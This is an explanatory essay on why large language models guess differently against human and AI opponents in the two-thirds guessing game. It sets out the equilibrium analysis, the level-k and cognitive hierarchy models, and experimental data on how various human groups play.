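# When AI plays differently against humans: accurate modelling of human players or bias against them

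## The question and the game theory it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play simple strategic games by reading the rules in a prompt and replying with a move. Many play differently depending on the opponent label, the words that identify the opponents as humans or other AI models. The guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins, provides a clear example. Kim (2025) tested 28 models on this game in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*. Most changed their guesses sharply with the label, and those models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against AIs.

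Kim concluded that such models have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning" and warned that they might discount what people tell them. This explanation attributes the models' play to a low estimate of human reasoning that is either wrong or unfounded. A less alarming explanation is that the models predict human play accurately and try to win. Most people new to this game think only a step or two ahead and guess well above 0, so a model has to guess higher than 0 to beat them.

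Both explanations predict a higher guess against humans, so we can't tell from a higher guess which is right. From a guess, we can infer at most what a player expects the others to do. (Saying that a language model "expects" something is shorthand for saying that its guess would make sense for a player with that expectation.) Whether the expectation is accurate depends on how people really guess, and Kim's experiment had no people in it. It compared each model's guesses under one label with the same model's guesses under another, without measuring which guess would have won against real people.

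People also change their play with the label, and their case shows how little the change proves by itself. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person version for money, once against fellow students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against the models. Eleven of them guessed 0 against the models, and six of those explained that the models would be able to reason their way to 0. In fact both models had guessed 50. So the students drew the same kind of distinction as Kim's models, with the lower guess going to the AIs, and it rested on a false belief about the AIs. (The mistake did them no harm. With two opponents at 50, any guess below 50 wins.)

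### The rules and the equilibrium

Economists also call the guessing game the p-beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who must pick the faces that other entrants will find prettiest. *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games* (Seel and Tsakas, 2017) traces the two-thirds version to a contest that Alain Ledoux ran in 1981. The economist Rosemarie Nagel turned it into a standard laboratory experiment. Under the rules in her paper *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), all players choose a number at the same time, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the target, which is p times the average of all the numbers. Everyone knows the fraction p in advance. The winner gets a fixed prize whatever the winning number is, players who tie split the prize, and everyone else gets nothing.

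A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given a particular belief about what the other players will do. It usually changes when that belief changes, so the rational guess depends on who is playing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own, so each choice is a best response to the others.

When p is below 1, the guessing game has exactly one equilibrium, in which everybody guesses 0. Nagel rules out any other by contradiction. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which someone guesses a positive number, and let k be the highest guess. The average cannot exceed k, so the target, which is a fraction of the average, is below k. A player who guesses k could then improve their chance of winning by guessing lower, so this is not an equilibrium. Everybody guessing 0 is an equilibrium because a player who alone guesses higher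 raises the target by only a small fraction of that guess and loses to those who stayed at 0.

A second route to 0 shows more clearly how much the equilibrium requires of the players. One choice weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. With p at two-thirds, the target can never exceed 66.7, even if everyone guesses 100, so 66.7 weakly dominates every number above it. A sensible player can rule out those numbers without knowing anything about the opponents. A player who also believes the others are sensible expects no guess above 66.7, so the target cannot exceed 44.4, and the numbers between 44.4 and 66.7 can be ruled out too. If the player believes that the others believe this as well, the highest remaining number drops to 29.6, and further levels of the same belief lower it to 19.8 and then 13.2. After ten rounds of elimination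 it is 1.7, and if the rounds continue forever, only 0 is left.

A player can make the first cut without any beliefs about the other players. Each later cut requires another layer of belief about other people's beliefs, and the whole sequence requires what game theorists call common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A player who doubts any layer has no reason to make further cuts.

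Seel and Tsakas show that if players may choose only whole numbers and p is two-thirds, both 0 and 1 survive elimination in a large group. If seventeen others all guess 1, for example, the target is about two-thirds, which is closer to 1 than to 0. Seel and Tsakas therefore warn against teaching the elimination argument too loosely, but the gap between 0 and 1 is far too small to matter for the difference that Kim found.

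### Why 0 loses to people who do not choose it

Suppose a share f of the players guess 0, and the rest make positive guesses that average q. The target is then two-thirds of (1 − f)q. A guess of 0 wins only if it is closer to the target than the lowest positive guess is, which requires the lowest positive guess to be more than twice the target. The lowest positive guess cannot be higher than the average, q. So 0 can win only if q is greater than four-thirds of (1 − f)q, which requires f to be more than a quarter.

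A guess of 0 can win outright only if more than a quarter of the players guess 0. In a group of five or more, a lone guess of 0 therefore always loses. In a group of three, a lone 0 makes up a third of the guesses, so it can win, but only if the lower of the other two guesses is more than four-fifths of the higher.

Nagel's sessions with p at two-thirds were played in groups of 15 to 18 students. In the first round, no one guessed 0, and the average guess was 36.73. If one player in a group of 18 guessed 0 and the other seventeen averaged 36.73, the target would be 23.1. The player who guessed 0, having followed the elimination argument to its end, would miss by 23 points and lose to anyone who guessed a positive number below 46.

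This is why a higher guess against humans may be the better one. The same reasoning applies to the other half of Kim's result, the guess of 0 against AI models. That guess is no more correct in itself than a guess of 0 against students, and it can win only if enough of the AI models also guess 0.

### The guess that hits its own target

If 0 is too low against students, a player should guess slightly less than p times the average they expect from the others. Against Nagel's students, that would be just under 24.5, which is two-thirds of 36.73. The guess should be slightly lower because it also counts towards the average and lowers it.

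Let there be n players, and let the n − 1 opponents average m. If the remaining player guesses x, the average of all the guesses is (x + (n − 1)m)/n, and the target is p times that. The guess lands exactly on the target when

x = p(x + (n − 1)m)/n.

Multiply both sides by n, collect the terms in x, and the result is

x = p(n − 1)m/(n − p).

With p = 2/3, n = 18 and m = 36.73, the numerator is 416.3 and the denominator is 17.33, so x is about 24.0. Correcting for the player's own weight lowers x by about half a point. Nagel noted that this correction is small in groups of this size and saw no indication that the students tried to compute it. The correction grows as the group shrinks: with the same m, x is 21.0 for three players and approaches 24.5 for a very large crowd. Kim's prompts did not give the number of players, so even someone who knew exactly how students guess could not have worked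 out a single number within that range.

The guess that equals the target it helps set is only a good approximation to the guess most likely to win, because the prize goes to the closest player and an exact hit earns nothing extra. In the extreme case where all seventeen opponents guess 36.73, a guess of 24.0 hits the target, but any guess from 11 to 36 also wins. In real groups, guesses vary more, and the winning range is much narrower.

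Uncertainty moves the best guess further from the expected target. A player might think that the target will be either 20 or 30, with even odds, and that several rivals will guess within a point or two of whichever it is. The expected target is 25, but guessing 25 never wins, while guessing 20 or 30 wins or shares the prize about half the time. *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests* (Breitmoser, 2012) makes the general point that guessing the expected target is not always a best response, even with more than two players. An earlier version of the argument, *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games* (Breitmoser, 2010), finds that this remains true after allowing for the player's own weight in the average.

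So 24.0 is more useful as a rough reference point than as an exact answer. I would not read much into a model guessing 22 instead of 24, but I would consider a guess of 0 or 50 meaningful.

### Two players

The game is different with only two players, because the lower guess always wins. The average lies halfway between the two guesses, and the target, p times the average, lies below that halfway point, so it is closer to the lower guess. A guess of 0, the lowest allowed, beats any positive guess and ties with another 0, so 0 weakly dominates every other choice.

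Beliefs about the opponent no longer affect the best choice, because no belief makes any other guess better than 0. A player who is certain that the opponent will guess 50 does just as well with 10 as with 0, but no better. The formula for x is a poor guide here. Against an opponent who guesses 36.73, it gives 18.4, which hits the target and wins, but a guess of 0 would also win.

Most people miss this at first. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, had 132 first-year university students start with the two-player game. In the first round, 13 of them chose 0, and the other 90% or so chose a number that 0 dominates. The two-player game is useful for the question about language models because no expectation about a single human opponent can make 20 a better guess than 0. Against a large group of humans, a model's expectations about their guesses may give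 it a good reason to guess 20.

### Two yardsticks

A researcher who has human guesses can judge a model's guess by how close it comes to the average human guess or to the best response, which is the guess that would have done best against those humans. With Nagel's students in a group of 18, the ideal guess is 36.7 by the first measure and about 24.0 by the second.

| Guess | Distance from the average human guess (36.7) | Distance from the guess that hits its own target (24.0) |
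|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 24.0 |
| 18 | 18.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
| 24.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| 36.7 | 0 | 12.7 |

A guess of 20, typical of Kim's models against humans, does badly on the first yardstick and fairly well on the second. A guess of 36.7 does perfectly on the first, because it matches the average student's guess, but badly on the second, because it overshoots the target by about 12 points.

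Both yardsticks are valid, but they serve different purposes. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, wants to know whether models can stand in for human subjects in experiments, so the test is resemblance. Teo describes the frontier models in an earlier experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues as landing "far short", at around 18 compared with the human average of 37. That is a fair verdict on the models as stand-ins, but it would be misleading about how well they understood people. A player who knew those people perfectly and was trying to win in a group of 18 would also have landed some 13 points below their average, so only the remaining 6 points could count as error.

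*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores 20 models separately on how closely they resemble human players and how well they do against them. The resemblance score compares the distribution of a model's choices with the distribution of human choices across several economic games. The success score is how often the model wins when it is entered in recorded guessing games with human players. The model that came closest to human choices, a small one that other researchers had trained on social-science survey data, won 2% of its sessions. GPT-4.1 was among the worst at reproducing human choices but tied for the highest win rate, 17%. These results suggest that imitating people and beating them are different skills, although the comparison is imperfect because the resemblance score covers more games than the win rate.

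What counts as a good win rate depends on the number of players. In a group of n equally good players, each wins one game in n on average, so 17% would be a poor result among three players but about three times the average among eighteen.

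## How people play: levels of reasoning and the experimental record

The best guess against people depends on what they will guess, and people's first guesses follow a pattern. Almost half of the 67 students in Nagel's sessions with p at two-thirds guessed close to 33 or close to 22, and few chose a number in between. These students seem to have started at 50, the middle of the range, and taken two-thirds once to get 33 or twice to get 22. The elimination argument does not explain those two numbers, since its first cuts fall at 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6.

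Nagel checked the starting point of players' reasoning in other sessions, where p was four-thirds and players had to aim above the average. A player who starts from 100 cannot take a step in that game, because four-thirds of 100 is outside the range. A player who starts from 50 and takes one step guesses 66.7, close to the median guess of 66.

### The level-k model

The level-k model turns this pattern into a theory. Level-0 players choose without strategy, and researchers usually assume that they pick at random, which makes their average 50. Level-1 players believe that everyone else is at level 0, so they guess two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level-2 players believe that everyone else is at level 1 and guess 22.2. Level-3 players guess 14.8, and in general a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. (These numbers leave out the small correction for the player's own weight in the average.)

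In this model, every player above level 0 reasons correctly from the doubtful belief that all the others stopped exactly one step earlier. If all the others guessed 33.3, then 22.2 would be a good choice. But in a population that mixes several levels, that belief is wrong for every player who holds it.

Extra steps of reasoning do not necessarily help a player win. The target for Nagel's students was about 24.5. A level-1 guess was 9 points too high, a level-2 guess 2 points too low, and a level-3 guess 10 points too low. About a quarter of the students guessed between 20 and 25, close to the best available choice. The pattern was similar in three sessions with p at one-half, where 48 students guessed 27.05 on average. The best choice there was about 13.5, and nearly 30% of the guesses were close to 12.5, the level-2 number for that game. Only 6 to 10% of guesses in any of the sessions reflected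 three or more steps.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), a player who takes k steps of thinking expects the others to take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps. This replaces the assumption that players expect everyone else to be exactly one step behind them. The player correctly judges how common these lower-step players are relative to each other, but overlooks anyone who takes k or more steps. Camerer and colleagues justify this omission by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overrate their own relative skill.

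The model also needs to say how many players take each number of steps. Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The formula's single parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. The ratio of k-step players to players one step below them is τ/k, which shrinks as k grows. A k-step player believes that the share of h-step players among the others is f(h) divided by the sum f(0) + … + f(k − 1).

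With tau at 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting new games, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one and 25% take two. A one-step player assumes that everyone else guesses at random and so guesses 33.3, as in the level-k model. A two-step player expects 40% zero-step and 60% one-step players, the ratio of 22 to 33. That mixture's average guess is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two-thirds of 40 is 26.7. A three-step player expects 28% zero-step, 41% one-step and 31% two-step players, which gives an average of 35.9 and a guess of 23.9.

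| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (tau = 1.5) | Share of players (tau = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

As the number of steps rises, level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3, which is two-thirds of 33.5, the average guess of the whole population in this example. A very deep thinker in the cognitive hierarchy model takes almost the whole population into account, so that player's belief is nearly correct and the guess is nearly the best one. In the level-k model, a very deep thinker expects all the others to be deep thinkers too and guesses much too low.

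*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cognitive hierarchy and level-k models are the two ends of one scale. It assumes that players mostly see others who think about as far as they do, as they might on a leaderboard or a feed, and take those people as typical. If each step of distance halves the chance of being noticed, a two-step player with tau at 1.5 guesses 25.0. The guess is 26.7 if the player notices everyone equally, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, and 22.2 if the player notices only the nearest level, as in the level-k model. The deepest reasoners can lose to moderate ones in the paper's model, because they assume that the unusual people they see are representative of all players.

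In both models, ordinary people believe that others reason less than they do, and Kim found the same attitude in language models.

### Quantal response

Players above level 0 in these two models never slip. Whatever they believe, they choose the best number for that belief. Quantal response models give up this assumption and let players make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option a is

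P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all the available options b. The parameter lambda measures precision. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. If one of two options pays a unit more than the other, a player with λ = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a player with λ = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

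The formula does not specify what a player believes about the others. In quantal response equilibrium, the version that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose imperfectly but know how often the others err and in which direction. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, describe this as the opposite of the level-k approach. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy players choose perfectly but misjudge each other.

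In a quantal response equilibrium, mistakes can only push guesses up from 0, since nobody can guess lower. The average guess is therefore above 0, and a player who knows that has a reason to guess above 0 too. This player expects others to be exactly as error-prone as they are, not less able.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) combines the two ideas in a model where players choose noisily and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model. In the paper's experiments, players' choices were noisy but responded to payoffs, and in some games players also underestimated others.

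### How well the models predict

Camerer and colleagues estimated tau separately for 24 sets of guessing-game data. The estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9, with a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61. The fitted model reproduces the average guess almost perfectly in nearly every set, but this is weak evidence for the model because they chose each tau to fit that average. The model also predicted the spread of the guesses fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and actual standard deviations across the 24 sets. This is better evidence because they had not used the spread to choose tau.

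They then tested the model on five collections of other games, including games in which players choose from a small table of payoffs and games in which they decide whether to enter a crowded market. It fitted better than Nash equilibrium in every collection, with a median tau of 1.55 across 60 separate estimates. It also explained why people are far from equilibrium in the guessing game but close to it in the market game, where the right number of players tend to enter even on the first try. It failed badly in three of the payoff-table games, because many people chose the equilibrium option and no number of steps from random play leads to it.

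It is easy to predict people's first attempts at a game better than Nash equilibrium does. The simple Poisson model has done less well against other behavioral models, and models that combine a few levels of reasoning with quantal response have predicted better. More flexible models fit any given data set more easily, so a fair comparison tests models on choices that researchers did not use to fit them.

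### What different groups of people guess

To win against people, a player has to predict their average guess, which varies a great deal between groups. Even in Nagel's four sessions with p at two-thirds, all with students in the same kind of classroom, first-round averages ranged from 32.9 to 39.7, giving targets from about 22 to 26. Some of this variation is chance, since a group of 18 is small and individual guesses vary widely.

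The typical student result has held up well. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had 72 University of Virginia students play the game in teams of two. The students' suggestions, made before hearing from their partners, averaged 36.56, almost exactly the 36.73 that Nagel found three decades earlier, and the two distributions are statistically indistinguishable. However, the study was replicating a 2014 experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski, whose participants averaged 43.93 under the same procedure. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the participants.

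The differences are larger outside the student laboratory. Camerer and colleagues list averages of 42.6 for 73 members of the board of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and 23.0 for 42 Caltech students. A gap of almost 20 points between samples of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Company chief executives averaged 37.9, slightly above a group of 80-year-olds caring for spouses with memory problems. Some of the smaller differences in the list mean little. For example, there were only 16 economics PhDs, so their average of 27.4 could easily have been several points higher or lower.

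The sharpest contrast is between two colleges in the same city. In groups of three, students at Pasadena City College guessed 47.5 on average, and Caltech students guessed 21.5. If a player's two opponents both guess their college's average, the guess that hits the target, counting the player's own guess, is about 27 at Pasadena City College and 12 at Caltech.

Professional training also lowers guesses. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) summarizes a 2008 experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel that compared students with audiences at conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions. In groups of 18, the students averaged 29 and the conference audiences 19. In groups of two, where 0 is the best choice whatever the other player chooses, the averages were 36 and 22, and 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audiences chose 0. The difference between the conference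 audiences' averages in the two games was not statistically significant.

*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares contests in three publications: the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Readers had one or two weeks to think and enter, and prizes ranged from about $600 in cash to a pair of transatlantic business-class flights. The 7,900 entries clustered around 33, 22 and the equilibrium, and few fell between the equilibrium and the third level. The winning numbers were 13 in the *Financial Times*, 16.99 in *Expansión* and 14.7 in *Spektrum*.

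The low *Financial Times* number may be partly due to the instructions, which included an example in which 20 won. After removing all guesses above 50, Nagel and colleagues found no significant difference between the British and German entries.

Large crowds don't always guess that low. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* reports an average guess of 32.2 and a target of 21.5. Although chess players spend much of their time thinking about what an opponent will do next, they guessed about as high as American high-school students. The same article mentions an internet version that Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007, which had a target of 24.13.

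The table compares these groups when p is two-thirds. The last column is two-thirds of the group's average, which is the best guess when the group is so large that one guess hardly changes the average.

| Population | Mean guess | Number to aim for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burchardi and Penczynski's participants | 43.9 | 29.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Caltech board | 42.6 | 28.4 | Camerer and colleagues |
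| Chief executives | 37.9 | 25.3 | Camerer and colleagues |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 24.7 | Camerer and colleagues |
| German students | 36.7 | 24.5 | Nagel |
| University of Virginia students | 36.6 | 24.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 21.7 | Camerer and colleagues |
| Chess players, online | 32.2 | 21.5 | ChessBase |
| Students in groups of 18 | 29 | 19.3 | Alekseenko and colleagues |
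| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 18.3 | Camerer and colleagues |
| *Expansión* readers | 25.5 | 17.0 | Nagel and colleagues |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 16.2 | Camerer and colleagues |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 15.3 | Camerer and colleagues |
| *Spektrum* readers | 22.1 | 14.7 | Nagel and colleagues |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 | Camerer and colleagues |
| Conference audiences in groups of 18 | 19 | 12.7 | Alekseenko and colleagues |
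| *Financial Times* readers | 18.9 | 12.6 | Nagel and colleagues |

The best guess against humans therefore depends on which humans are playing, and ranges from about 13 to about 29. A guess of 20, typical of Kim's models, is 5 points too low for the chief executives and 7 points too high for the game theorists. None of these groups is a sample of humanity in general, and a player told only that the others are human has to decide which kind of people they are likely to be.

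How people play also depends on the circumstances. When Nagel's students played again after seeing the results, their guesses fell quickly, and by the fourth round the session averages were between 3.2 and 16.7. So the best guess against the same people changes within an hour. Higher prizes also seem to increase the depth of reasoning. In a variant where the equilibrium is 72, Camerer and colleagues estimated about twice as many steps of reasoning when the prize was $4 per person instead of $1. Alekseenko and colleagues cite experiments in which stress raised players' guesses and teams of three or four outperformed individuals.

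Time to think has a smaller effect. None of the Bonn students in Nagel's laboratory sessions guessed 0, the equilibrium, after thinking for about five minutes, while roughly 7% of students in Barcelona chose the equilibrium when they had a week. The share was 13% among newspaper readers and between 20% and 40% in sessions with game theorists.

### What the newspaper readers were thinking

Comments sent in to the newspaper contests show that players can make extreme guesses because they overestimate how far others will reason. Nagel and colleagues randomly sampled 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had worked out the equilibrium. Twenty-one of those readers guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 guessed higher, evidently because they doubted that everyone else would work it out, but most still allowed too little for this and guessed below 10, when the winning number was 14.7.

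Readers who tried the game out on others did better. Of the 21 *Spektrum* readers who said they had run their own trial with friends, relatives or classes, half guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One reader ran an internet contest with 150 people, found that the winning number in that contest was 14.81, and submitted 14.2 to *Spektrum*, half a point from the winner. The group is small and self-selected, and its members may have been better players anyway, but their results fit the idea that measuring how people guess is more useful than reasoning about how they should guess.

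### Other games that reveal steps of reasoning

One guess is weak evidence of how somebody thinks, because someone who guesses 22 may be a level-2 player or may have picked a favorite number. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) therefore gave people a series of two-person guessing games with different rules. As Grosskopf and Nagel explain, the two partners had different multipliers, and players earned more the closer they came to their own target. Finding the equilibrium took from 3 to 52 rounds of elimination, depending on the game. A player who follows one level throughout makes a recognizable pattern of guesses, which is much less likely to occur by chance than a single matching guess. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could assign a type to 55 of their 88 subjects.

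Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which the starting point for players' reasoning is easy to see. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the opponent also gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the opponent would naturally ask for 20, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player undercuts that with 19, a level-2 player asks for 18 and a level-3 player asks for 17.

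Asking for 19 instead of 20 gives up one unit for a chance at 20 more, so it has a higher expected payoff whenever the opponent has more than a 5% chance of asking for 20. The same reasoning gives the equilibrium, in which players randomize so that every amount from 15 to 20 has the same expected payoff. They ask for 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Half of all requests should then be 15 or 16, but according to Wang and colleagues, people concentrate on 19, 18 and 17, the choices that correspond to one, two and three steps of reasoning.

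Much as in the guessing game, the best request against people is one below a number that many of them choose, allowing for the unit lost with each step down. If most opponents ask for 17 to 19, a request of 15 seldom wins the bonus, because the opponent must ask for 16, yet a player who follows the equilibrium asks for 15 a quarter of the time.

### Does level 0 exist?

Researchers have usually assumed how level-0 players behave, and every higher level depends on that assumption. If level-0 players average 60 instead of 50, a level-1 player should guess 40 and a level-2 player 26.7. With the usual average of 50, a guess of 26.7 would fall between levels 1 and 2.

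Wang and colleagues tried to find out what people believe about non-strategic players. Each member of a two-person team suggested a guess and wrote one message to persuade the partner to adopt it. This gave players a reason to explain their reasoning, and research assistants read the messages to identify each player's starting point and number of reasoning steps. Thirty-five of the 72 students revealed a belief about how non-strategic players guess. Their beliefs averaged 57.57, significantly above 50, though 13 of them named exactly 50. Starting from 57.57, players at the first three levels would guess 38.4, 25.6 and 17.1.

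Eleven students were classified as level-0 players from the same messages, and their suggestions averaged 49.82. This average did not differ statistically significantly from what the others expected, and Wang and colleagues conclude that beliefs and behavior agree. With only 11 level-0 players, though, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of several points.

Asking people to explain their reasoning might change how they play. Camerer and colleagues mention that people sometimes take more steps of reasoning when researchers also ask for their beliefs. The results here show little sign of that. The Virginia students guessed like Nagel's, and in the *Expansión* contest, entries with comments averaged 25.2 and those without averaged 25.5.

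The assumption about level 0 did not hold in another game. Goeree and colleagues (2018) rearranged the 11–20 game by placing the amounts in a row of boxes, running from 19 at the far left down to 11, with 20 at the far right. A player now wins the bonus by choosing the box just to the left of the opponent's. A level-1 player who expects 20 should choose the box next to it, which contains 11, and reaching the 19 at the far left takes nine steps. Yet people often choose the boxes with 19 and 20. Taken literally, the standard model implies that many of them reasoned nine steps ahead.

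Goeree and colleagues attributed the result to noise, meaning that players make errors and expect errors from others at every step. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment, found the same crowding, and suggest a simpler partial explanation, that some players may choose 19 non-strategically because it is a large amount. Of the 31 students they classed as level-0 in this game, only 12 chose 20, and 8 chose 19. The other students' beliefs about level-0 play did not match these choices, so people who judge naive players well in the guessing game can misjudge them in another game.

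### Guesses above 67

About 10% of Nagel's students with p at two-thirds guessed above 67, although such a guess can never do better than 66.7, whatever the others choose. Players at level 1 or above would not guess this high, so the cognitive hierarchy model can explain these guesses only as random choices by zero-step players. Camerer and colleagues estimate tau at 1.1 for Nagel's students, which makes a third of them zero-step players. A third of random guesses fall above 66.7, so the model predicts about 11%, very close to the observed 10%.

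That agreement supports the numbers but not the explanation, because people have other reasons for guessing high. Nagel and colleagues learned of attempts to form coalitions in all three newspaper contests. In one attempt, the organizer emailed friends asking them to enter 100 and pass the request on, hoping to raise the average and win with a higher number than anyone else would expect. The guess alone doesn't show whether someone was helping this scheme or had misread the rules.

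### Does a person have a level?

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether each person has a fixed level of reasoning that carries over from one game to the next. They used two families of games and found that strategic sophistication varied between them. Alekseenko and colleagues take this as a warning against drawing general conclusions from the guessing game. A group that takes one or two steps of reasoning there may take more or fewer in a negotiation or an auction.

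People's levels of reasoning are more consistent within a single game. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) describes a study by Danz and colleagues that estimated levels separately from people's choices and from their stated beliefs, and found that the two estimates usually agreed. Gill and Rosokha used both kinds of data together in a study of 394 students who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate or to take advantage of each other. Before each game, the students chose a complete strategy from a list of ten. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

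Choices alone would not have shown a student's level, because a student who always defects may expect opponents to choose strategies at random (a level-1 belief) or to defect every time (a level-2 belief). Gill and Rosokha therefore classified students only when both the strategy and the belief were close to what a level predicts. A substantial share fitted level 1 or level 2. Students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2, which also became more common as students gained experience between the first game and the last.

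Some people may not reason in levels. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, had people recruited online play the guessing game for six values of p, from 0.3 to 1, without seeing results between rounds. Anyone who reasons in steps, whatever their starting point or mixture of beliefs, should guess higher as p rises, by increasing amounts. Only about 25% of the players guessed in this pattern. Someone could do so without reasoning in steps, so 25% is closer to an upper limit on the share of step-by-step reasoners than an estimate of it.

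This is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer a person's reasoning from a guess, but a much smaller one for a player trying to win. The target depends on the average of the guesses, however people arrived at them. A player who knows that a room of students will average about 37 can aim for 24 without knowing whether anyone is at level 2. Levels become important when the player has no data for the people or the game and has to extrapolate from other groups.

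## What a player can work out and what a player believes about others

Two kinds of player can guess 22 in the guessing game. One can reason only two steps, from 50 to 33 and from 33 to 22. The other could follow the elimination argument all the way to 0, but expects everyone else to stop at 33 and guesses 22 because it is a good response to that.

Only the player who could reason further is modelling the opponents. The limited player also acts as if the others will guess 33, but does so because of their own limit and would do the same whoever the others were. To tell such players apart, researchers have to separate how well a player reasons from the player's attributed rationality, which is the level of reasoning the player acts as if others have.

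A high guess is therefore poor evidence of weak reasoning. People who expect others to have limited reasoning capacity are rational to stop early themselves, according to the Berlin School of Economics' summary of a study by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler. Likewise, any of Kim's language models that guesses 0 against AIs can evidently produce the equilibrium answer, so its guess of 20 against humans does not show the limit of its ability.

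### Changing the opponents

Separating a player's reasoning ability from their beliefs about others takes two guesses against different opponents. If the second opponents are more sophisticated, a player who could have reasoned further the first time should guess lower, while a player who was already at their limit may not be able to adjust.

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) ran this experiment with undergraduates in groups of eight, with p at two-thirds and a prize of $10. In one version, 91 students played among themselves. In another, 99 students each played against seven economics graduate students, who had chosen their numbers a few days earlier. Students were told in the instructions that these opponents had training in such games. In a third, 85 students each played against seven computers that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

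Players facing the computers don't have to judge how their opponents will reason, because the computers' guesses average 50. In a group of eight, the guess that hits its own target is therefore 31.8, and anyone who can reason at least one step should guess about that. Further steps don't help. Of the students who faced computers, 49% guessed between 30 and 37, compared with 25% of those who faced their classmates. Some people who would have looked like level-2 or level-3 players against classmates seem to have correctly played like level-1 players against the computers.

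Guesses were lower against the graduate students, averaging 28.6 compared with 35.1 against classmates. 10% of the guesses against the graduate students were below 1, while nobody guessed that low against classmates.

These comparisons involve different students in different classes, so Agranov and colleagues also had 54 students make eight guesses each, every one for a different mixture of computers and graduate students. The students made all eight guesses before learning any results, and one guess, chosen at random, counted for money. As graduate students replaced computers, about 43% of the 54 lowered their guess at least once and never raised it. Another 44% moved up and down without any consistent direction.

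| Graduate students among the seven opponents | Average guess, all students | Students who lowered their guesses | Students with no consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 1 | 35.8 | 31.3 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 34.8 | 29.1 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 23.8 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 21.7 | 46.8 |
| 6 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 45.9 |
| 7 | 30.8 | 16.2 | 45.4 |

The students who lowered their guesses went from about one step of reasoning to almost three when only their opponents had changed, without learning anything new about the game. An observer would have called them level-1 players from their first guess alone and placed them near level 3 from their last. Agranov and colleagues also fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to each mixture, and their estimate of tau doubled from 0.81 to 1.62. Researchers usually take tau as a measure of how far a population thinks,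 but here it changed with what the population believed about its opponents.

Students may have taken the ordered list of mixtures as a hint that their guesses ought to fall. Agranov and colleagues reply that almost half of the students did not follow any such pattern, but the list could still have influenced the others. However, the students who faced a single kind of opponent had no list to follow, and their guesses shifted in the same direction.

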